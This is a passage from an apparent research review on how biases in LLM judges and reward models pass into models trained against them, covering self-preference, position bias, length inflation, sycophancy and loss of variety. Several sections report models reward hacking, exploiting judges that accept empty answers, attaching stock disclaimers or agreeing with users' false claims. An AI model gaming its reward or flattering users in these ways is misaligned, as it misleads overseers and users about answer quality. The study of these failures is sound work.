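To test the effect of style, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either humorous or "attractive", and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel. With the attractive style, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 2.0 to 1.2, a difference of four verdicts out of 500.

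The large drop for the small Llama model suggests that wording contributes to self-preference, and the rest could come from content. The experiment cannot show why wording matters, because rewriting the judge's answer makes it harder to recognize and also removes much of the advantage it gets from being familiar.

To test the effect of training data, the researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, from UltraChat-200k. Llama then scored 2.1 points and Qwen 1.1 when each judged the other's answers against its own. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had fine-tuned on different data scored 6.1 and 7.6. The paper also lists scores of 10.5 and 2.1 under the same model names, probably for the base models. If so, fine-tuning on the shared data lowered Qwen's score by only one point.

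Shared training data may reduce self-preference by making the judge's answers and the trained model's answers more alike, by giving the two models similar standards of judgment, or both. This does not mean that a developer should train both models on the same data, because the judge might compare its own answers with the trained model's more fairly while still favoring both over those of a model with different training, as in preference leakage.

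### Stated authorship

Researchers can use labels to change a text's supposed author without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their label, even when the labels were swapped, but only on one of two news collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose from the same 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences. The models then rated all 300 selections on a 7-point scale.

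Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Most of this reflected the quality of the selections and the judges' general leniency. After adjusting for both and excluding two judges that gave nearly every selection the same ratings, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero. The same analysis with all ten judges found 0.18 points, but the effect was no longer significant once the analysis allowed it to vary between judges.

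The researchers then told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, and who had really made it had no significant effect. The changes from the ratings without labels show that some judges raised the score of supposed own work, some lowered the score of supposed work by others, and six did both:

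| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The effect was smaller and less uniform on 90 research proposals, which the researchers had rewritten in a common style. On a 10-point scale, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

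Chae and colleagues regard the result without labels as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had characteristic choices that should have been familiar to it. But all the models chose from the same sentences, so the wording, which largely determines perplexity, could not give any of them an advantage. The experiment shows that a label can bias a judge independently of style, but it is weaker evidence about why judges favor text like their own when it is unlabeled.

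### What each cause would do in training

A preference for familiar text rewards any model that writes like the judge, even one with no relation to it. Suppose the judge's reward is

reward = quality − c × ln(perplexity)

where c is the strength of the preference and the perplexity is the judge's. With c = 1, "Boil six minutes" earns about 0.69 more than "Simmer six minutes", although the advice is equally good. If the trained model writes both versions during GRPO, the update makes "Boil" more probable. The same preference can act on every prompt, so small rewards for the judge's habitual wording can add up.

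A judge also favors any model's answers when they contain mistakes the judge would make. If some answers in a group contain such a mistake and others are correct, training favors the mistake. Because this bias depends on content, rewriting all the answers in one style would not prevent it.

A judge's bonus for stated authorship usually has no such effect. Training prompts rarely name the author, and all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same model. If a label raised every score in the group by 0.4, the mean would also rise by 0.4 and the advantages would not change.

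Self-recognition would give no advantage to a model other than the judge, unless that model's text became similar enough for the judge to mistake it for its own. When a model judges its own answers, a constant bonus for recognized answers cancels out if it recognizes all of them. If it recognizes only some, training favors the more recognizable ones. The bonus also doesn't cancel out in DPO when the judge compares its own answers with another model's. The judge's answers would win more often than they deserve, and the trained model would learn to write more like the judge.

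## Which biases can a trained model inherit, and when does training enlarge them?

A trained model writes an answer to a prompt but never sees the judge's prompt, so it cannot learn to have its answer placed first in a comparison or labeled with the judge's name. It can learn only features of the answer itself, such as length, or of the answer in relation to the prompt, such as agreement with an opinion the user expresses there.

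| What the judge favors | Can the trained model produce it? | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Length, formatting or a confident tone | Yes | The feature becomes more common |
| Wording that the judge finds familiar | Yes | The model's wording moves toward the judge's |
| A mistake that the judge would also make | Yes, on prompts that invite it | The mistake becomes more common |
| Agreement with the user | Yes, by reading the prompt | The model agrees more, even with false claims |
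| The first or second position | No | Noise if the order is random; a bias toward one source if it is fixed |
| Every answer equally (general leniency) | No | None in GRPO |

### Position bias in preference labels

Let Δ be the better answer's lead in quality on the Bradley-Terry scale, and δ the bonus that the judge gives to whichever answer comes first. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting judges, likewise estimates the order effect separately from the preference. If a program shuffles the order at random, the better answer comes first half the time, and

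P(better answer wins) = ½[σ(Δ + δ) + σ(Δ − δ)]

If the better answer's lead Δ is 1, it wins 73% of the time when the judge has no position bias (δ = 0), 69% when δ = 1, and 61% when δ = 2. A reward model trained on the labels from the δ = 2 judge would estimate the lead at 0.45 instead of 1. If the two answers are equally good, each wins half the time however large δ is. Position bias therefore weakens the training signal without skewing it, and it weakens other biases in the labels, such as a bonus for length, in the same way.

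Randomizing the order of the answers also neutralizes position biases that don't show up in an average across questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with chance, but its verdicts showed a statistically significant position effect on 24 of the 29.

A fixed order is more harmful. Suppose a developer always shows source A's answer first and source B's second. When the two are equally good, A's answer wins with probability σ(δ), or 73% for δ = 1, and a model trained on these verdicts can learn to write like A. If 60% of A's answers and 20% of B's are long, A's answer is the longer one in 86% of the pairs that differ in length. In those pairs, the labels favor the longer answer about two thirds of the time, even though the judge ignores length.

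Some judges' verdicts depend heavily on the order of the responses they compare. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved the score of one judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on a test of instruction following. Its developers randomize the order when they collect rewards for training.

A fixed order does less damage when the judge compares every new answer with the same reference, as in *Step 3.5 Flash*. All the answers in a GRPO group get the same bonus, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the verdict is only a win or a loss, a strong bias could make every answer win, and the group would provide no training signal.

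### The optimum under a KL penalty

For features that the model can produce, the KL penalty limits how far training can go. For a single prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximize

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers y, π is the trained model and π_ref is the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. At the maximum, a small change in any π(y) must bring no gain, so

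r(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

The optimum therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers are long, that long and short answers are equally good, and that the judge scores long answers 0.1 higher. The starting odds of a long answer are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. At β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies these odds by e², or 7.4, and the share of long answers rises to 65%. At β = 0.02, the factor is e⁵, or 148, and the share rises to 97%.

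GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this relation is exponential, so equal increases in reward multiply the odds by equal factors. They also point out that two answers with the same reward keep their starting odds relative to each other at any β. If length is unrelated to quality, a judge with no preference about length therefore leaves the share of long answers at 20%.

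The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A bonus of 0.1 is large on a scale from 0 to 1 but small on a scale from 0 to 9.

The penalty also restrains common features less than rare ones. At β = 0.02, moving from 20% long answers to 97% adds 0.029 to the penalty and 0.077 to the reward. If only 0.1% of the starting model's answers were long, reaching 97% would add about 0.13 to the penalty and less than 0.10 to the reward, so the optimum would be only 13%. *ARMOR* (2026) makes a similar point about training models to reason: a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the starting model already produces them.

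Without a KL penalty, which some developers leave out, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. A model that maximizes the reward alone would always give the first. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure toward a single outcome comes from maximizing expected reward, and the KL penalty only opposes it.

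### A preference for familiar wording

The same formula shows what happens when a judge favors predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward as quality plus α·ln π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the preference and the starting model's own probability stands for familiarity. The optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β)·exp(quality/β)

Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 69% and 31%. If α is twice β, they become 77% and 23%. The preference breaks the tie between the answers and makes the more common one even more common. *Verbalized Sampling* reports such a preference in human ratings, based on 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness.

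The formula fits a model that judges itself, at least at the start of training. If the judge is a different model with probabilities π_J, the trained model gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to π_ref(y)·π_J(y)^(α/β). It then moves toward answers that are likely under both π_ref and π_J, and a larger α/β gives the judge's probabilities more weight.

### DPO and the judge's win rate

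In DPO, the judge's win rates imply a reward even though it gives no scores. Suppose the same starting model writes long answers 20% of the time, long and short answers are equally good, and the judge picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds of giving a long answer are higher by a factor of e^(gap/β), or about 58, which raises the share of long answers from 20% to about 94%.

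In general, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by the judge's odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, this factor equals the judge's odds of 1.5, and the share of long answers rises only from 20% to 27%. Any smaller β amplifies the judge's preference. Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model reproduces the judge's odds only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often.

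Even a weak bias can matter when β is small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found what it calls a mild preference for longer answers, which won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons derived from judges' rankings. If longer answers won at that rate in the DPO example, the optimal policy would give long answers 52% of the time, up from 20%. However, some of the longer answers in the real data may have won because they were better.

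*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that these effects persist as the preference data grow. More labels reduce random error, but they also make the estimate of the judge's bias more precise, so DPO fits that bias more closely.

A separate reward model can enlarge the bias before the main training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in reward models to their training data and concluded that the usual training process magnifies subtle patterns in that data.

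### Selecting the best of eight

A developer can use the judge as a filter, keeping only the highest-scoring of eight answers to each prompt for the model to imitate. Suppose all the answers are equally good, each has a 20% chance of being long, and the judge makes no random errors but gives long answers a bonus. The selected answer is then long whenever at least one of the eight is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The size of the bonus makes no difference, because any bonus breaks the tie.

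Now suppose quality varies, with scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to length. A length bonus of 0.1 then rarely decides which answer wins, and only about 22% of the selected answers are long. But the KL optimum gives 65% long answers at β = 0.05 whether or not quality varies, as long as quality and length are unrelated, because the bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer by the same factor at every level of quality.

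GRPO behaves more like selection, because it divides each reward by the spread within the group. Suppose two of eight equally good answers are long. The long answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the short ones −0.58, whether the bonus for length is 0.1 or 0.001. A tiny bias can therefore supply almost the whole training signal on prompts where the model's answers hardly differ in quality. If quality varies by a full point, a bonus of 0.1 shifts the advantage by only about 0.1.

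### Why real runs stop short

The optimum is what unlimited training would produce in a model that could adjust the probability of every answer separately. A real model adjusts all its answers through the same weights, and developers stop after a limited number of steps. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) qualify their own analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* in the same way, noting that real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons and that the model's capacity and the available computing power limit training. DPO also trains only on the answers in its pairs, so the model has to generalize to the rest.

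The examples also assume that the bonus stays constant and that long answers stay as good as short ones. In practice, a judge may stop adding credit beyond a certain length, and very long answers may become worse. Either would stop the growth earlier than the formula implies.

The formula still gives the direction of training. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, each update under the penalty is a step toward π*. Stopping early leaves the model closer to its starting point, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, it cannot remove the bias entirely, because the target is biased. When β is zero, the length of the run is one of the few limits on how much the bias grows.

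### Amplification as a covariance

A bias can grow only if the model's answers differ in the favored feature. Shapira and colleagues prove this for the KL optimum, which they use to explain why models often become more sycophantic, or readier to agree with a user's false belief, after training on preferences. Their result applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

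Here p is the starting share of answers with the feature. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ for answers with the feature, m₀ for answers without it, and Z for all answers. In the first length example, p is 0.2, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.28, so the share rises by 0.45, from 0.2 to 0.65.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the feature. It is zero if no answer has the feature or if every answer does, and largest when half do. With the same bonus of 0.1 for length, the optimum depends on the starting share as follows:

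| Long answers at the start | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% |
| 20% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |

When β is large relative to the rewards, the change is approximately the covariance between the feature and the reward, divided by β:

change in share ≈ p(1 − p) × (quality gap + bias) / β

The quality gap is how much better answers with the feature are on average. If long answers are 0.05 better, this adds to the judge's bonus of 0.1, and their share at the exact optimum for β = 0.05 rises from 65% to 83%. If they are 0.1 worse throughout, the gap cancels the bonus and their share stays at 20%. A judge can therefore have a bias that never appears in the trained model, and a feature can spread without any bias in its favor if it accompanies good answers.

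When β is small, an average can even be misleading about the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. Suppose that 20% of answers are long, and that short answers all score 0, while 90% of long answers score −0.1 and the other 10% score +0.5. Long answers then score 0.04 less on average, and at β = 1 their share falls slightly. At β = 0.1, the high-scoring long answers outweigh the others, and the share of long answers rises to 79%. A static test that reports only the judge's average bias would not reveal this increase.

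A similar problem arises when a reward model learns from pairwise labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, the average difference in reward between two kinds of answer depends on the average log-odds, not on the number of pairs in which one kind is favored. If agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine kinds of pair but only 2% of the time in a tenth, their average log-odds are −0.21. A reward model that fits these labels exactly would give agreeing answers a lower average reward, even though the judge leans toward them in nine of the ten kinds of pair.

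To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then let the model answer without those instructions and selected the highest-scoring of N answers. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favored it and less common on the others, which is the direction the theory predicted for selection. The evidence for training is weaker because it comes from comparing one trained model with its starting point.

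Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the covariance to single updates, so their version does not assume that training reaches an optimum. For a feature of the answer,

change in average feature = Cov(new probability / old probability, feature)

where the covariance is over the answers of the model before the update. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, and it also covers traits that the reward does not target. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it did not. The formula tracked the changes closely, but it accounts for each update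 after the fact and cannot forecast a whole run.

Adding a known bias to a judge tests this more directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against a rubric judge and added a 0.5 bonus for one feature at a time, such as certain words or self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers attribute the two exceptions to the feature being rare in those tasks, which fits the factor p(1 − p), but they did not test this by making the feature more common.

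In the six settings where exploitation occurred, it began between step 68 and step 478. It began earlier where the feature was more strongly associated with doing the task well during the first 60 steps. The two latest starts were in settings where answers with the feature were less likely to do the task well (odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57), and the earliest was where the ratio was 1.02. The sum of quality gap and bias would predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from only six runs.

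### Which flaw does training find first?

Some judges accept answers with no real content, such as a stray symbol, an opening phrase with no work after it, or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict which of these flaws a model will exploit. For each flaw they calculated

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × false-positive rate

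The false-positive rate here is the share of answers with a given flaw that the judge accepts. Exposure is the expected number of these wrongly rewarded answers in each training step. If a step has 256 answers, 2% of them have the flaw, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3 (256 × 0.02 × 0.6).

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems whose solutions were whole numbers. Only 19 of 174,760 answers naturally contained any of the 14 kinds of flaw, so Lyu and colleagues raised the rates by including examples of each flaw in a short round of fine-tuning, at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. The experiment can show which flaw comes to dominate once several are present, but not how often models would start exploiting judges on their own. In three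 runs without the planted examples, no exploitation occurred.

The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 33 runs with planted examples. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 and was the most frequent in only 2. The model exploited no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs, and higher exposure led to earlier exploitation.

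Those fine-tuning sets were unusually contaminated, with flaws in about a quarter of the examples. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in all six runs. In one run, the first flaw appeared in 1.4% of answers and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, so its exposure was 3.2. The second appeared in 1.9% of answers, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, so its exposure was 1.4. The model exploited the less frequent flaw first.

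The covariance account explains why exposure works. For a rare flaw, p(1 − p) is close to p, and the gap in average reward is close to the flaw's false-positive rate minus the judge's acceptance rate for ordinary answers. When the judge accepts few ordinary answers, the product of p(1 − p) and this gap is close to exposure.

This also helps explain why the model exploited flaws only on hard problems, those that it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, the advantage of an accepted answer is

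A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Accepted answers received advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. If the judge accepts answers with a particular flaw 60% of the time, those answers therefore do much better than average on hard problems and no better on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, but the difference in acceptance remained among problems from a single source.

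A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it in training. Fine-tuning one of the judges raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the model exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had also made the judge accept two kinds of empty answer more than 60% of the time, up from 13% and 37%.

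Exposure predicts only which flaw takes hold first, because the starting rates lose their relevance as training changes the model. In six of the runs, a second flaw that the judge accepted more often than the first later took hold. Once most answers in a group have the first flaw, they largely set the average reward, and only answers that the judge accepts more often can become more common. Two runs had the same judge and the same two planted flaws. The second flaw overtook the first in one run, but in the other it had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the first flaw remained dominant.

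## Do models trained against a judge become longer-winded and more uniform in style?

Models trained against a judge or a reward model usually come to write longer answers, in some experiments two or three times as long. It is hard to tell how much of this growth comes from a bias in the judge, because the grading criteria can also reward length. Trained models also tend to give more similar answers, but much of that similarity appears before training uses any judge.

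### One model trained under different judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues at UC Berkeley provide the clearest comparison. They trained five medical models with the same rubrics but different judges, and report answer lengths for four of them on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. This test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (about 4,000 characters). The last column of the table comes from a second test, on all 3,931 English prompts, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

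| Judge used in training | Mean length (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more | Score, 1,024-token limit | Score, 8,192-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 | 0.322 |

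After only 100 training steps, answers were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as the untrained model's. The true growth was probably larger, because a length limit cut many answers short.

The model trained under gpt-oss-120b, the judge that lengthened answers most, scored lowest in the first test, below even the untrained model. Truncation probably explains most of this, since an unfinished answer gets no credit for advice it never reached, and the same model scored well above the untrained one when it was allowed 8,192 tokens. But models that wrote long answers more often did not always gain more from the higher limit. The model trained under DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 4,000 characters far more often than the one trained under GPT-4o-mini, yet gained about half as much (0.021 against 0.043).

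Training also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. gpt-oss-120b was therefore probably scoring many unfinished answers by the end of the run it judged, and it did not mark them down enough to keep answers from getting longer.

Because the rubrics were identical, the differences in length between the trained models must come from the judges or from chance. With only one medical run per judge, chance is hard to rule out. The growth in length common to all four models could also come from the rubrics. No KL penalty limited this growth, because the researchers included the penalty in their written objective but set its coefficient, β, to zero in the runs.

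The scores also depend on the grader, which was GPT-4o-mini in both tests. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash regrade the answers from the second test, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge fell from 0.339 to 0.308, while the score of the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge fell only from 0.338 to 0.332.

### Length growth under a reward model

Training was making models' answers longer before rubric judges came into use. In 2023, researchers studying reinforcement learning from human feedback linked this growth to reward models' tendency to score long answers higher. The self-rewarding model that Yuan and colleagues described in 2024 also wrote longer answers with each round of training.

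Length inflation persists with newer reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models for chat, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They compared standard GRPO with a version that rescales each reward according to the answer's length.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per answer |
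|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | Rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| | Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | Rescaled rewards | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Standard GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard. With rescaled rewards, the model scored slightly higher at almost its original length, so the improvement did not depend on the extra text. For Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score and made answers 2.7 times as long.

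Response length doubled even though the same reward model had penalized padded mathematics solutions in the test by Fein and colleagues. That test poorly predicted what the reward model would reward in chat.

Answers can also grow longer in training that uses no judge or reward model. Li, Lou and colleagues ran GRPO on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's solutions to MATH500 problems grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Its solutions to the harder AIME 2024 problems became shorter. Longer answers after training therefore do not by themselves show that a judge favors length.

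### Rubrics that reward content for being present

A judge that applies its rubric correctly can still make answers longer if the rubric mainly rewards including things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 medical criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%.

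Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, nine naming facts to include and one forbidding false claims. If an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting one more criterion and a 5% chance of introducing the answer's first false claim, it raises the expected reward by 0.02 and lowers it by 0.005, for a net gain of 0.015. A sentence that meets no criterion doesn't lower the reward, because no criterion mentions length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also notes that under a weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

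Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met 42.5% of the presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%, but its share of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which suggests that the model learned to attach stock warnings.

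Three stronger models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

With the rubrics, the same three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. These raters are also language models and were instructed to mark down padding, but all three agreed on the direction of each of these changes.

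Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training to see whether length and rubric satisfaction rise together. Longer answers met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how well answers met the other criteria. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

HealthBench, the test that the Berkeley group used, creates the same incentive, because 76.1% of the weight in its own rubrics rewards answers for including something. In the run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 as answers to its prompts grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, but raters without rubrics gave the longer answers a slightly lower overall mark. A model can therefore score higher on HealthBench after rubric training while its answers get worse overall.

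### Penalties, rescaling and low-rank training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues tried a length penalty in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Mean length fell from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score in the first test rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But the penalty also reduced the share of answers reaching 4,000 characters from 42.9% to 0.2%, so the score may have risen only because the test cut off fewer answers. The model trained without the penalty scored 0.339 when the limit was 8,192 tokens, and the penalty could still lower the score under that limit.

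A penalty that is simply subtracted from the reward can also make very short, poor answers profitable. Li, Lou and colleagues avoid this by multiplying instead:

rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

They use α = 0.33. If the group's average is 400 tokens, a 400-token answer's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.60, while an 800-token answer's falls from 0.9 to 0.54. Shortening a bad answer helps very little. Halving a 400-token answer adds 0.085 to its rescaled reward if the original reward was 0.8, but only 0.011 if it was 0.1. Because length is measured relative to the group's average, answers can also be longer on prompts that need it.

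In a short trial at the start of training, the researchers choose the largest α for which an answer with the group's top reward and average length almost always gets a rescaled reward no lower than the group's mean. With α = 1, answers became much shorter but improved little over the original model's. With the chosen value, length first rose and then fell during training, whereas under standard GRPO it rose throughout.

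Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restrains length indirectly. It freezes the model's weights and trains only small matrices added to them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that LoRA gave nearly the same score as full training (0.295 against 0.296), with a mean length of 1,629 characters, close to the untrained model's. (In their text they give lower averages for both models, 1,058 and 2,930 characters, which differ in the same direction.)

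LoRA may keep answers short because the model learns less overall. It lowered the score from 0.317 to 0.295 with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge, and from 0.330 to 0.295 with two judges combined. The researchers suspect that LoRA's small matrices, rather than the quality of the judge, limited all three models.

### Habits of style

The strongest evidence that a model can pick up a judge's stylistic preferences comes from experiments that add a known bonus to the reward and change nothing else. Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. In five of the six runs, the rewarded feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after the model began exploiting the bonus.

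The format was the exception. When simply asked to produce it, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the share of high-scoring answers with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A model's own ability can thus limit how quickly it learns to produce what a judge rewards.

The habits also made the models worse at the task. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, compared with 27.3 for the model rewarded for certain words and 23.7 for the one rewarded for self-praise. Because these bonuses were large and artificial, the experiment shows that a model can pick up such habits, but not how often ordinary judges cause them.

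OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a commercial model. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

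OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the answers with those words scored higher on the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a prompted judge, a reward model or something else.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI suspects a loop in which developers reuse a model's rewarded answers as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and used the words even more often.

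The link between the reward and the words is well supported, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The account of how the habit spread is less certain, because it relies on two rates rising together and on the contents of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI does not report testing this account by retraining the model without the reward.

### Loss of variety

Training against a judge may also make a model's answers more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model judges and reward models preferred the most typical answers to open-ended questions. If a trained model inherits that preference, its answers should converge. But answers also converge during other kinds of training, so the judge may not be the cause.

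Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of the 7B Olmo 3 model through training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
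|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
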